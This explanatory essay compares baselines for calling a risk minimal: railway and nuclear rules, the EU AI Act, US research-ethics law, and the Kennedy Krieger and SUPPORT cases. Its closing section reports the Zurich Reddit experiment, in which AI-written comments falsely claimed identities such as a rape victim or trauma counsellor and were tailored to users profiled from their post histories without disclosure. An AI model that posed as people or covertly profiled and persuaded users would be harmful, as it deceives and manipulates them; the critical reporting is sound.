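# Choosing a baseline for what counts as minimal risk in AI deployment

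## What a risk baseline is, and the three main candidates

A risk baseline is the situation or performance against which people compare a system's risk. Calling the risk of an artificial intelligence (AI) system "minimal" normally means that it is low enough to need little or no special justification or oversight, and whether a risk counts as low depends on the baseline. The three main candidates are the risks of everyday life, the record of the people who now do the task, and what would happen without the system to the people it affects. A system can pass one comparison and fail another, so two people can agree on every measurement of its safety and still disagree about whether its risk is minimal.

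The problem is older than AI. Railway engineers, nuclear regulators and committees that approve research on human subjects all had to decide what level of risk was low enough. Their methods reappear, sometimes under other names, in current arguments about driverless cars, medical software and large language models.

### Absolute risk and marginal risk

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and applies it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

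Adding up harms of different severity requires choosing how to weight them. Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter (2016), in *A possible universal approach for risk assessments*, report that the signalling department at the Swiss Federal Railways counts ten severe injuries as equal to one death. Sykora, Holicky and colleagues (2018), in *Human Safety Criteria for Risk-Based Structural Design*, give an example from the research literature in which a major injury counts as half a death. Suppose an old signalling system kills one person a year, and its replacement would kill nobody but severely injure four. The old system scores 1 under either set of weights, while the replacement scores 0.4 with the Swiss weights, which makes it an improvement, and 2 with the others, which makes it twice as bad.

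Once an analyst has a figure for risk, there are two ways to judge it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, distinguish absolute risk, the total amount, from marginal risk, the difference from a baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk under the baseline

A positive result means that the system adds risk, and a negative result means that it removes some. An absolute limit uses only the first term on the right, because the system passes if its risk is below a fixed number, whatever the alternatives are. A marginal judgement uses both terms, so someone has to choose what goes into the second.

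### Three baselines applied to one triage tool

In an invented example, software sorts patients by how urgently they need a doctor, and its mistakes harm 3 in every 10,000 patients. For simplicity, all the harms in this example are assumed to be equally serious.

The everyday-life baseline is the level of risk people ordinarily face in daily life. Research-ethics law defines minimal risk by this kind of comparison. If we assume the everyday limit is 1 harm in 10,000, the tool does not qualify as minimal risk.

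The human-performance baseline is the record of people doing the same task. The tool passes comfortably against the average nurse in the example, who harms 5 patients in 10,000, but fails against a senior nurse, who harms only 2. A human baseline is therefore incomplete until it specifies which humans. SAE Update (2023), a magazine for vehicle engineers, made the same point about automated cars: crash statistics for the average driver include people who were drunk, speeding or texting, and a buyer might reasonably want a car at least as safe as a sober, attentive driver.

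The non-deployment baseline is what would happen to the same patients without the tool, which depends on where they are. In a hospital where a senior nurse would otherwise see them, 2 in 10,000 would be harmed. In a clinic with no nurse, they would go without help, and 8 in 10,000 would be harmed.

| Baseline | Harms per 10,000 under the baseline | Marginal risk of the tool | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
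| Everyday life (assumed limit) | 1 | +2 | Fails |
| Human performance, average nurse | 5 | −2 | Passes |
| Non-deployment, hospital with a senior nurse | 2 | +1 | Fails |
| Non-deployment, clinic with no nurse | 8 | −5 | Passes |

Every row describes the same tool. Its maker could truthfully advertise it as safer than the average nurse, but the hospital could still refuse it because it would harm one more patient in 10,000 than the nurse it replaced. The human-performance and non-deployment baselines give the same result only where the nurse who would otherwise have been on duty is average.

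Every nurse in the example, including the senior one, also fails the everyday-life baseline. A committee can use this baseline to judge whether the tool exposes patients to more than ordinary danger, but not to decide whether to replace a nurse with software, because both options fail it.

Rates can also mislead when a new system reaches more people than the old one did. Suppose average nurses saw 10,000 patients a year and harmed 5, while another 90,000 got no help and suffered 72 harms that no nurse recorded. If a cheap new tool serves all 100,000 and harms 30, total harm falls from 77 to 30. Comparing only the tool's 30 harms with the nurses' 5 would make harm appear to have risen sixfold. The non-deployment baseline avoids this error because it counts harms to the same 100,000 patients with and without the tool.

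It is also the hardest of the three to measure. Nurses leave records, but patients who never saw anyone mostly do not, so an analyst has to estimate what happened to them using data from similar clinics or from before the tool arrived.

Comparisons have a practical advantage over absolute limits. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk generally easier to measure, since catastrophic outcomes are rare, depend on context and leave little data for estimating an absolute probability. Suppose, for example, that hospital records catch only one harm in four, for both the triage tool and nurses. The tool then appears to harm 0.75 patients in 10,000 and the average nurse 1.25. The tool still correctly appears safer than the nurse, but it also appears to meet the everyday limit of 1, when it actually harms 3. An error that affects both sides equally doesn't change which one looks safer, but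 it can change whether either appears to meet a fixed limit.

The drawback of a comparison is that it doesn't test whether the baseline itself is acceptable. If nurses harmed 500 of every 10,000 patients, a tool that harmed 499 would pass. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that AI developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models. Some of these baselines change with every release, so total risk can climb even though each increase looks small.

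### Two railway rules

Railway engineers in Europe have used explicit baselines for decades. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) describes the three ways EU law lets them show that a change to the railway is acceptably safe: follow an established code of practice, compare the change with a similar existing system, or estimate the risk explicitly. Van Veen notes that the method deals with changes to an existing system and assumes that the current situation is safe.

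The comparison with an existing system is called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). Haugen and Rausand's *Risk acceptance criteria* gives the French rule that a new guided transport system must offer a level of risk at least as good, overall, as that of any equivalent existing system. The rule sets no numerical limit, so the engineer has to find one by measuring the existing system. For a driverless train, the existing system includes a driver, so GAMAB becomes a human-performance baseline.

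A system that merely equals its predecessor satisfies "at least", although Haugen and Rausand read the phrase as a demand for continuous improvement. "Globally" means that engineers compare total risk and may let one danger grow if another shrinks by more. A new metro could cause more deaths at the platform edge and still pass because it had nearly abolished collisions, but the people who die may then be different people. Similarly, the triage tool's 3 harms might all fall on children, whom the nurses had treated safely, and a comparison of totals would not reveal it.

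Germany has applied another rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM). According to Haugen and Rausand, it counts deaths from "technological facts" (work, machines, transport, do-it-yourself jobs, entertainment and sport) rather than the natural causes its name suggests. In developed countries, this death rate is lowest between the ages of 5 and 15. The rule sets this minimum at 2 deaths per 10,000 people per year and allows a new transport system to add at most 1 in 100,000, a twentieth of that rate.

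MEM is thus an everyday-life baseline, taken from the group for whom everyday life is safest. Designers, however, receive it as a fixed ceiling, so nobody needs to repeat the comparison for each project. But death rates among the young have kept falling in almost all countries, so a reference rate that nobody updates becomes higher relative to actual death rates, and the allowance becomes more generous than intended. The allowance also applies to one system at a time. Twenty new systems, each using all of it, would add a risk of death equal to the reference rate, doubling that rate for anyone exposed to them all.

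To apply the ceiling, the Swiss signalling engineers estimate the total deaths a hazard would cause and divide them among the people most exposed, such as daily commuters. If a hazard killed one passenger every ten years and 20,000 commuters shared the danger equally, each would carry a risk of 5 in a million a year, half the MEM limit of 1 in 100,000 that Bianco and colleagues use for passengers. They allow 1 in 10,000 for train drivers because they reason that a driver has more power than a commuter to prevent an accident. Above these limits, the railway must act whatever the cost. Below them, it weighs the cost of each further safety measure against the harm avoided. In the engineers' experience, passengers usually fall within the limit and railway workers more often exceed it.

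A past safety record can also be used to set a maximum acceptable risk. Sykora and colleagues describe targets that other researchers derived from accidents on Italian, Austrian and German railways, on the assumption that the safety of the last two or three decades was acceptable. For accidents that kill between 1 and 10 people, the target is one per billion train-kilometres. A 50-kilometre tunnel with 200 trains a day carries 3.65 million train-kilometres a year, so the target works out to one such accident in about 270 years, which the paper rounds to 300. For accidents that kill more than 100 people, the target for the same tunnel is one in 30,000 years. These targets depend on the initial assumption, because analysts who thought the railways of those decades too dangerous could not have derived a target from the same data in this way.

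CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), the European standard for railway safety, includes both rules in an informative annex, which offers guidance but imposes no requirement. The annex calls the French principle GAME, replacing *aussi bon* with *équivalent*, which makes it clearer that equal safety is enough. Outside the railways, ISO 21448, a safety standard for assisted and automated driving, lists both rules among the possible grounds for accepting risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) stresses that engineers need a benchmark before they can derive a criterion from either rule.

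### The UK nuclear limits

British nuclear regulation uses fixed risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues, citing the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, report that a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these thresholds, the general British approach to industrial risk requires operators to reduce risk to as low as is reasonably practicable. *Risk Acceptance Criteria in the Landbased Process Industry* (Lundteigen, 2009) gives the same upper limit for the public around hazardous British plants generally, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the workers inside them.

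Regulators may have made comparisons when they chose these figures, but an operator who applies them doesn't compare the plant with any alternative. A reactor that exposed its neighbours to a risk of 2 in 10,000 would fail even if it replaced a coal plant that killed more of them. It would pass under a non-deployment baseline. The absolute limit prevents a badly chosen baseline from justifying a high risk to the neighbours, but in this case it also blocks a change that would make them safer.

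Fixed limits also require stronger evidence. EU railway law includes one alongside its comparisons. Van Veen cites the rule that engineers need not further reduce the risk of a technical failure with catastrophic potential if it occurs no more than once in a billion operating hours, or about 114,000 years of operation for a single machine. Tests alone cannot confirm such a low rate, and van Veen doubts they would reveal even failures a hundred or a thousand times more frequent. Engineers have to calculate the rate from models of how components fail, and he warns that for something entirely new, much of the data in those models is educated guesses.

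### "Minimal risk" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024 with duties that take effect in stages, sorts AI systems into tiers by what people use them for. The Act prohibits some practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses in areas such as education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Some other uses carry only transparency duties. The European Commission calls the remaining uses "minimal risk". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, describe the tiers as they stood in the drafts, and the basic scheme survived.

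Putting a system in this leftover class doesn't require comparing it with daily life, a human or its own absence, or estimating its risk. As Koessler and colleagues observe, the Act does not define its categories by the likelihood and severity of harm. Emergency patient triage is on the high-risk list, so the invented tool, if used in an emergency department, would be high-risk whether it harmed 3 patients in 10,000 or 3 in 10 million. A more harmful product whose use appears on no list would count as minimal risk, although other law, such as product liability, would still apply to it. The label therefore has little in common with "minimal risk" in research ethics, where a committee must make a comparison before using the term.

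The size of the risk does matter within the high-risk tier. Article 9(5) requires providers to manage risks so that the residual risk (what remains after safety measures) "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The article doesn't specify a number or a baseline for that judgment.

The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this unworkable and pointed to medical devices, where the Commission had insisted on the same phrase with no allowance for cost. Certification bodies complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised their clients to keep the economic reasoning in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's 2023 amendments, which added reasonableness and the weighing of costs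 and benefits. The adopted text requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and mentions neither cost nor a comparison.

A baseline may still come into use. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that medical device manufacturers can now show that they use state-of-the-art safety measures as evidence that they have reduced risk as far as possible, and they expected the same for high-risk AI. Each developer would then be compared with the current practice of other developers, which is close to the reasoning of GAMAB. The baseline would depend heavily on who documents current practice. Under the Act, that task falls largely to the European standards bodies, including CENELEC, which publishes the railway standard.

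## The research-ethics rule: whose daily life sets the standard?

US federal regulations that protect research participants have defined "minimal risk" since 1981. Committees called institutional review boards apply the core of these regulations, known as the Common Rule, to proposed studies before they start. The definition uses the risks of daily life as its baseline but doesn't specify whose daily life, and scholars and federal advisers have argued about the omission for more than forty years.

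### The definition and what depends on it

The definition of minimal risk, now at 45 CFR 46.102(j) and cited in older works as 46.102(i), covers "the probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort" that researchers anticipate. The National Research Council's *Proposed Revisions to the Common Rule for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2014) found that review boards often balance probability and magnitude badly, rating a study as more than minimal risk because of a tiny chance of serious harm or a high chance of something trivial. The word "discomfort" extends the test to passing experiences such as nausea, embarrassment and fear, as the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) explains.

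The risks of the research must be "not greater in and of themselves" than the risks they are compared with. The phrase most naturally means that the board considers the research risks alone and does not allow more risk because a study is valuable.

The rule compares a study's risks with those "ordinarily" met in daily life or those of "routine physical or psychological examinations or tests". Because "or" joins the two standards, a study can apparently qualify under either. The second is much easier to specify. For a child, the Institute of Medicine suggests an ordinary check-up, which might include measuring height and weight, taking blood, testing hearing and vision, and giving vaccinations. Daily life covers far more activities and a wider range of danger.

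A study that meets the definition of minimal risk may qualify for expedited review, in which one or a few board members decide instead of the full board. It may also go ahead without participants' informed consent if it meets several other conditions. *Waived Consent in Perinatal/Neonatal Research* describes minimal risk as the first and most decisive condition for waiving consent. A similar question about consent arose later, when researchers posted AI-written comments on Reddit without telling readers.

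The definition matters most for children, who cannot legally consent for themselves. According to *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (Shah, Whittle and colleagues, 2004), the regulations allow a board to approve a study that offers a child no prospect of direct benefit if the risk is minimal. The study then needs one parent's permission and, where the child is able to give it, the child's agreement.

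The regulations don't define the next level, a "minor increase" over minimal risk. At this level, both parents must normally agree, the procedure must be reasonably similar to what the children already experience or can expect, and the study must be likely to produce knowledge about a disorder or condition they have. Above this level, only the Secretary of Health and Human Services can approve the study, after consulting experts and the public. Healthy children in a control group don't have the disorder or condition being studied, so researchers generally cannot expose them to more than minimal risk.

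### How the reference group disappeared from the rule

The first proposal did name a reference group. In 1977 the National Commission, a federal body that drew up principles for research on human subjects, defined minimal risk for children by the daily lives and routine examinations "of healthy children". This is a uniform standard, which sets the same limit for everyone.

When the Department of Health and Human Services issued its regulations in 1981, it took a different position in response to public comments. The preamble described minimal risk by the daily life "of the subjects of the research", a relative standard under which the limit depends on the lives of the people enrolled. But the department put neither this phrase nor the earlier one into the regulation itself, so a board could find official support for both readings.

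The regulations specify whose daily life sets the standard only for research on prisoners, where boards must compare the risk with the lives of healthy persons. Without the phrase "healthy persons", a researcher could have argued that a dangerous study was minimal risk because prison is already dangerous. The National Research Council suggested the phrase as a starting point for a definition that would cover everyone.

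Federal advisers have since returned to a uniform standard. The Institute of Medicine's committee, agreeing with several earlier groups, tied minimal risk to the experiences of average, healthy, normal children. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) referred to "the average person" in the general population. The National Research Council noticed that "healthy" doesn't exclude people who are physically well but live with violence, and recommended "healthy persons living in safe environments". These recommendations are only advisory. A conference described in *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* urged regulators to adopt SACHRP's reading as official guidance, but the regulation still doesn't specify whose daily life sets the standard.

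Under a uniform limit, the same procedure can be minimal risk for one group and not for another, because it can affect people differently. SACHRP's *Understanding Minimal Risk* gives the example of an hour-long interview with cancer patients about end-of-life decisions. The interview would probably distress newly diagnosed patients more than an average person's day would, so for them the risk is more than minimal. Members of a support group for the terminally ill have discussed the subject many times, so the same interview may upset them little enough to fall under the limit.

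Familiarity counts here because it reduces the harm. In another example, researchers want to take three bone marrow samples in five days from leukaemia patients, all of whom have had the procedure before. Their experience doesn't change the limit for minimal risk. The procedure also hurts as much as it did the first time, and the chance of infection or bleeding is no lower, so SACHRP rates the study as more than minimal risk.

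SACHRP's hardest case involves villages in South Asia after a tsunami and prolonged civil unrest. Researchers want to hold group discussions about access to foreign aid, and villagers who criticise the local authorities could face retaliation. This danger is small compared with the hunger, illness and violence around them. The committee still applies the limit based on an average life, and the study exceeds it. Under a relative standard, research that would be too risky elsewhere could count as minimal risk in these villages.

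### Arguments for different reference groups

The philosopher Loretta Kopelman supplied much of the case against the relative standard, and the Institute of Medicine adopted her arguments. The threshold is meant to identify risks low enough for children to bear for other people's benefit. A relative standard defeats that purpose by setting the highest limits for the children who already face the most danger. If children in one district were three times as likely to suffer a serious injury on a given day as children in another, researchers could impose three times as much risk on the first group and still call it minimal. The Institute of Medicine considered this unjust and added that it could cause social conflict once parents in poor districts understood it.

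Kopelman also criticised the appeal to daily life itself. She thought the amount of risk people normally meet was even less clear than what it was meant to explain, the amount of risk a child may bear in research. Resnik (2005), in *Eliminating the daily life risks standard from the definition of minimal risk*, proposed removing the daily life half of the definition and keeping the half about routine examinations. Boards would then have a short list of procedures to consult and would be more likely to agree.

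Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, accepts that a standard based on routine medical examinations would be clearer but rejects it. A doctor examines a healthy child to find problems early, so any risk comes with a possible medical benefit to that child. The minimal-risk threshold is for research that offers no such benefit, and it's hard to see why the risks of an examination should set the limit for that research.

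Nelson and Ross argued in 2005 for a single standard for all children. Binik groups them with writers who base that standard on family life, specifically the risks to which parents may properly expose a child. She sees a difficulty in this because good parents disagree. John Stuart Mill's father had him learning Greek at three, and Mill later blamed this education for the severe depression he suffered at twenty. The same education also helped make him one of the most influential philosophers of his time. A review board would struggle to say whether such a childhood belongs in the standard.

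Snyder and colleagues defend a relative standard for risks that come from a community's environment, where they argue that the usual objections are weaker than most commentators believe. They apply this argument to a possible HIV vaccine trial among adolescents in South Africa. There are strong reasons to include young people in such trials. In sub-Saharan Africa, girls and young women made up 10% of the population but 25% of new HIV infections in 2020, according to *Ethical considerations for involving adolescents in biomedical HIV prevention research*.

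These figures show how much adolescents could gain from a vaccine, but that potential benefit doesn't make an injection or a blood test any safer. A regulator could take the need into account without raising the limit for minimal risk. The American rules already allow slightly riskier research about a child's "disorder or condition", and the Institute of Medicine wanted this phrase to cover some healthy children at risk of serious illness. South Africa's Medical Research Council adopted wording that weighs against a relative standard. According to Wendler's *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* (2006), the wording limits the comparison to the daily lives of people "in a stable society", which prevents researchers from using a war zone as the baseline.

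In *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children* (2014), Binik argues that the standard should come from children who are "not unduly burdened by their daily lives". She means children who fare well, which she says requires, among other things, health, close relationships, play, bodily integrity, intellectual activity and happiness. A "healthy children" standard would include a physically healthy child with violent parents, but hers would not. Her standard is uniform in practice, since every study faces the same limit, but choosing the group requires a theory of what makes a child's life go well. In *Why the Debate over Minimal Risk Needs to be Reconsidered*, Binik and Weijer argue that framing the debate as a contest between uniform and relative standards hinders progress.

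### The Kennedy Krieger lead-paint study

A study in Baltimore illustrates what a relative standard could permit. In the 1990s the Kennedy Krieger Institute, a children's medical and research centre affiliated with Johns Hopkins University, tested cheaper ways of reducing lead-paint hazards in old rental houses. Lead can permanently damage a child's brain, and removing it completely cost more than many landlords would pay. The researchers compared houses given several levels of partial treatment with fully treated houses and modern ones. Families with young children lived in the houses, and the researchers measured lead in the dust and in the children's blood.

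In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), Maryland's highest court allowed two families' lawsuits to proceed and strongly condemned the research. It held that parents could not consent to their child taking part in research that carried risk and offered no treatment. The court later explained that by risk it meant anything beyond the minimal risk present in any activity.

Under a relative standard, the researchers would have had a good argument for calling the risk minimal. Lead paint was common in the old, cheap housing where such families lived, and a child in a partly treated house might have been exposed to less lead than the neighbours' children. That argument fails under a uniform standard, because healthy children in safe homes don't ordinarily live with lead dust.

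The non-deployment baseline gives a third answer, which could differ from family to family. A child who would otherwise have lived in an untreated house was probably better off in the study. But according to the court, the researchers encouraged landlords to rent to families with young children. If one of those families would otherwise have found a home without lead, the study made its child worse off. Average lead levels in the neighbourhood would not show this. The study might also have helped poor children generally by giving landlords an affordable treatment. That is a reason for doing the research, but it doesn't reduce the risk to the children in it.

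### Measuring everyday risk

Even boards that agree on a reference group need to know how much risk its members face. To find out how boards judged this in practice, Shah and colleagues telephoned the chairs of American review boards that assessed research on children. Of the 224 eligible chairs, 188 took part between May and August 2002. The researchers asked them to rate the risk of procedures done on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. They did not define minimal risk at this stage because they assumed that the chairs knew the definition.

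| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blood sample | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey on sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electromyography (a test of muscles and nerves) | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

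The remaining chairs mostly answered that they didn't know. The blood sample was the only procedure that a majority rated as minimal risk. Allergy skin tests are routine in medicine, yet 70% of chairs rated them above minimal risk, and more than a quarter considered them too dangerous for a board to approve without a benefit to the child. Chairs who relied on the definition "a great deal" were more likely than those who hardly used it to put blood samples, electromyography and the survey in a higher risk category, so using the definition didn't bring chairs closer to the researchers' own view.

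The interviewers also asked about a lumbar puncture (a needle into the lower back to draw spinal fluid) without sedation. Only 18% of chairs rated it as minimal risk or a minor increase over minimal risk for healthy children, but 38% did for ill children who had already had many. Shah and colleagues suspected that some chairs were using a relative standard, though a chair might instead believe that an experienced child finds the needle less frightening, as in SACHRP's interview example. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The chairs were also judging invented studies by telephone, and a full board reviewing a real proposal with its own specialists might decide differently.

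Shah and colleagues thought the answers on the drug study were especially hard to defend. They estimated that a car trip across town in rush hour gives a child about a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the same as in the study. If so, 59% of chairs rejected a risk that parents accept every day.

A year later, Wendler, a co-author of the survey, and other colleagues tried to measure everyday risks using existing statistics on accidents and injuries. Car trips carried the highest risk of death among children's ordinary activities, averaging about 0.06 deaths per million trips for children up to 14 and 0.4 per million for those aged 15 to 19. A risk of 1 in 100,000 is 10 per million, roughly 170 times the figure for the younger group. A rush-hour trip may be riskier than average, but hardly by that much. By these figures, the 59% were right to think the drug study far more dangerous for an 11-year-old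 than a car ride.

For less serious harms, by contrast, the 2005 study by Wendler and colleagues concluded that boards were often too cautious. It estimated that a million instances of playing basketball lead to about 1,900 injuries, including 180 broken bones, so a research procedure could hurt a fair number of children and still be no worse than sport. California Healthline's *Recent JAMA Study Looks at Risk Standards for Child Enrollees* also reported the opposite worry, that the standard could create a "false sense of security" because ordinary childhood is fairly dangerous. It gave children's risk of going to hospital with an injury as up to 1 in 250.

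Because a study may carry a higher risk of bruises than a car trip and a lower risk of death, boards also need a way to compare different harms. Rid, Emanuel and Wendler, in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research* (2010), proposed a method with four steps:

1. List the harms that the research procedure could cause.
2. Place each harm on a scale of seven levels. A bruise is negligible, an uncomplicated fracture moderate, the loss of a finger major, and death catastrophic.
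3. Estimate how likely each harm is.
4. Compare this with the likelihood of harms at the same level in an everyday activity, such as driving or sport.

The procedure passes only if its risks are comparable with everyday risks at every level. This test avoids the weights the Swiss railway engineers needed, and it's stricter than the French railway rule, which compares only total risk. The board still has to use some judgement. Rid and colleagues ask, for example, whether a fracture risk of 25 in 100,000 should count as the same as one of 20 in 100,000. The method also works with any comparison activity, so somebody has to choose one first.

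### The objection that common risks are not acceptable risks

Measuring the risks children face each day doesn't show that researchers may impose equal risks. The main objection to the everyday-life baseline is that people take daily risks for the benefits. A child on a climbing frame may break an arm, but she gets exercise, friends and fun. In research without direct benefit, she would face the same risk and get none of these. Some everyday dangers, such as bullying, have no such justification and are common only because nobody has managed to stop them.

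Legal and popular practices can be poor guides too. The Institute of Medicine imagined researchers arguing that hitting children in an experiment posed minimal risk because state law allowed schools to spank pupils and most residents approved.

Freedman, Fuks and Weijer offered an early reply in 1993. A child who spends an hour in a clinic isn't on the playground during that hour, so the risk of research partly replaces the risk she would have faced anyway. Binik accepts this for some procedures but notes that it fails when the effects last. If a child takes an experimental drug and then goes cycling, she bears both risks at once. The argument also leaves out the hour of play the child loses, even though she may face no more danger in the clinic than on the playground.

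Freedman and colleagues also argued that society considers daily risks acceptable rather than merely tolerating them. Wendler doubted this. Psychologists have shown that people judge risks badly, underestimating common causes of death and assuming that accidents happen to others. If parents accept car travel partly because they don't think about crashes, their acceptance is weak evidence that the risk is justified.

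Binik replies that parents wouldn't stop driving if they knew the statistics. She thinks people accept everyday risks because of the kind of life these risks make possible for themselves and their community. For example, children may cut their hands sorting recycling, which mainly benefits other people, and they ride along on a parent's work errand that doesn't benefit them. In her view, the baseline should consist of activities that are acceptable even without a benefit to the child, done with the usual precautions, such as riding in a car with a seat belt on.

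Rid and colleagues made a similar choice when they tested their method. They used driving and sport because they thought most people would let someone ride in a car to a charity event, or play in a charity basketball game, without any personal gain. Wendler had earlier proposed using charitable activities alone as the standard. Binik objects that this would leave out babies, who don't do charity work. The house-building charity Habitat for Humanity, for example, doesn't accept helpers under five.

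These replies meet the objection by changing the baseline. Before the risks children ordinarily face can set the limit, someone has to remove those that only a personal benefit could justify. That seems right morally, but it makes the standard harder to measure. Accident records show how many children get hurt in cars, but not whether the trip was for the child's own good. Binik accepts this, saying that figures may inform the threshold but should not primarily determine it, since knowing that recycling carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a cut doesn't tell a parent whether a child should recycle. Two boards could therefore read the same statistics and still set different limits, which is the problem Resnik wanted to remove.

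### SUPPORT: risk compared with usual care

Babies born extremely early spend their days in intensive care, so comparing their daily life with a healthy child's is of little use to their doctors. In practice, the relevant baseline is the treatment they would otherwise get. A large American trial called SUPPORT led to a public dispute over how to apply this baseline.

Premature babies often need extra oxygen. Too much can damage their eyes, and too little can harm the brain or kill them. Between 2005 and 2009, the SUPPORT trial randomly assigned 1,316 infants at 22 centres to a target range of either 85–89% or 91–95% for oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. The trial also compared two kinds of breathing support. Parents gave consent before the birth.

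*Retinopathy of prematurity* reports that 19.9% of infants in the lower-oxygen group died, compared with 16.2% in the higher-oxygen group, or about 37 more deaths per 1,000 infants. This difference was only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of 1.01 to 1.60. Severe eye disease was less common with lower oxygen, at 8.6% compared with 17.9%.

In 2013 the federal Office for Human Research Protections wrote to the University of Alabama about the trial. According to *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials*, the office had investigated after an anonymous complaint by parents, and it found that the researchers had failed to tell families about "reasonably foreseeable risks". The consent documents didn't list death or impaired vision as risks of the research.

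The investigators defended the trial using a non-deployment baseline. *Comparative effectiveness research* recounts their report that both ranges lay within the limits doctors already used. They also argued that, when the trial began, there was no adequate evidence that infants at the higher end survived more often. On this view, the babies faced grave dangers because they were premature, and joining the trial did not add to those dangers.

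This may be true of the trial as a whole but false for a particular baby. Suppose that without the trial, doctors would have kept half the infants in each range, with the same death rates as in the trial. About 18% would have died either way, so the marginal risk of the trial is zero. But if a baby's doctor would have chosen the higher range and the trial assigned the lower one, that baby's risk of death rose from 16.2% to 19.9%. For a baby moved the other way, the risk fell by the same amount. Parents deciding about one child have reason to care about this possible change in risk.

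The defence also depends on what usual care was. *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management* compared the trial's ranges with those that 14 intensive care units intended to use for similar babies. Every unit set its upper limit between 92% and 98%, whereas the trial's lower-oxygen group had an upper limit of 89%. Some units did allow saturation to fall as low as the trial did, but within a wider range. Each level in the trial's lower range could therefore be within normal practice even though the range as a whole was not. The higher-oxygen group's range did match the usual pattern. The levels that babies actually reached may have differed from the intended ranges, but the comparison weakens the claim that both groups received ordinary care.

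Later evidence made the lower oxygen range look worse. In BOOST II, a similar set of trials, 23.1% of infants died with lower oxygen and 15.9% with higher. A Canadian-led trial found a much smaller gap, 16.6% against 15.3%. *Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia* summarises a pooled analysis of five trials that raised concern about more deaths at the lower targets. None of this was available to the parents who signed the SUPPORT forms, so it can't settle what the investigators should have foreseen. The investigators did know that the question was open, which is different from knowing that the two ranges were equally risky.

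SUPPORT asked for consent, but its critics and defenders were also arguing about trials that might not. *Waived Consent in Perinatal/Neonatal Research* reports that some researchers want boards to consider waiving consent for trials that compare two treatments already in use. Such a trial might add almost no risk compared with usual care, but if one baby in six dies in it, its risk won't look minimal compared with everyday life, whatever caused the deaths. The regulation mentions daily life and routine examinations, but not the care a patient would otherwise have received.

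## The Reddit persuasion experiment: AI posts judged to be minimal risk

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum, without telling its members. When the forum's moderators complained, the university replied that the risks were minimal. It didn't specify a baseline, but the researchers suggested one by comparing their few posts a day with the thousands already on the forum.

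### What the researchers did

The forum has almost four million members. They post opinions and invite others to argue against them, and an author who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". The researchers used deltas to measure persuasion. In their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they describe assigning each post at random to one of three kinds of AI reply:

- For generic replies, the language models saw only the post.
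- For personalised replies, another model first read up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
- For community-style replies, the team used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

The software drafted 16 replies to each post, a model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the team's accounts posted it.

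The researchers said they read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. But the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*) found comments in which the AI claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% made a first-person claim to some identity or experience. The moderators put the total at about 1,700, and The Decoder gives 1,783.

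| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Forum members | 3% | 2–3% |

The team commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that were later deleted, so these rates come from the remaining 478. If posters who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the AI rates are too high. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the team did not control for bots and trolls, so some of the "human" comments may also have come from bots.

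### The ethics review and the moderators' complaint

The university's arts and social sciences ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies in a larger project. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The researchers told nobody on the forum about the study until they had finished, and they broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI.

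The moderators also objected that the team had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again, when the plan it had reviewed was for arguments based on values. 404 Media published the team's instructions to the profiling model in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

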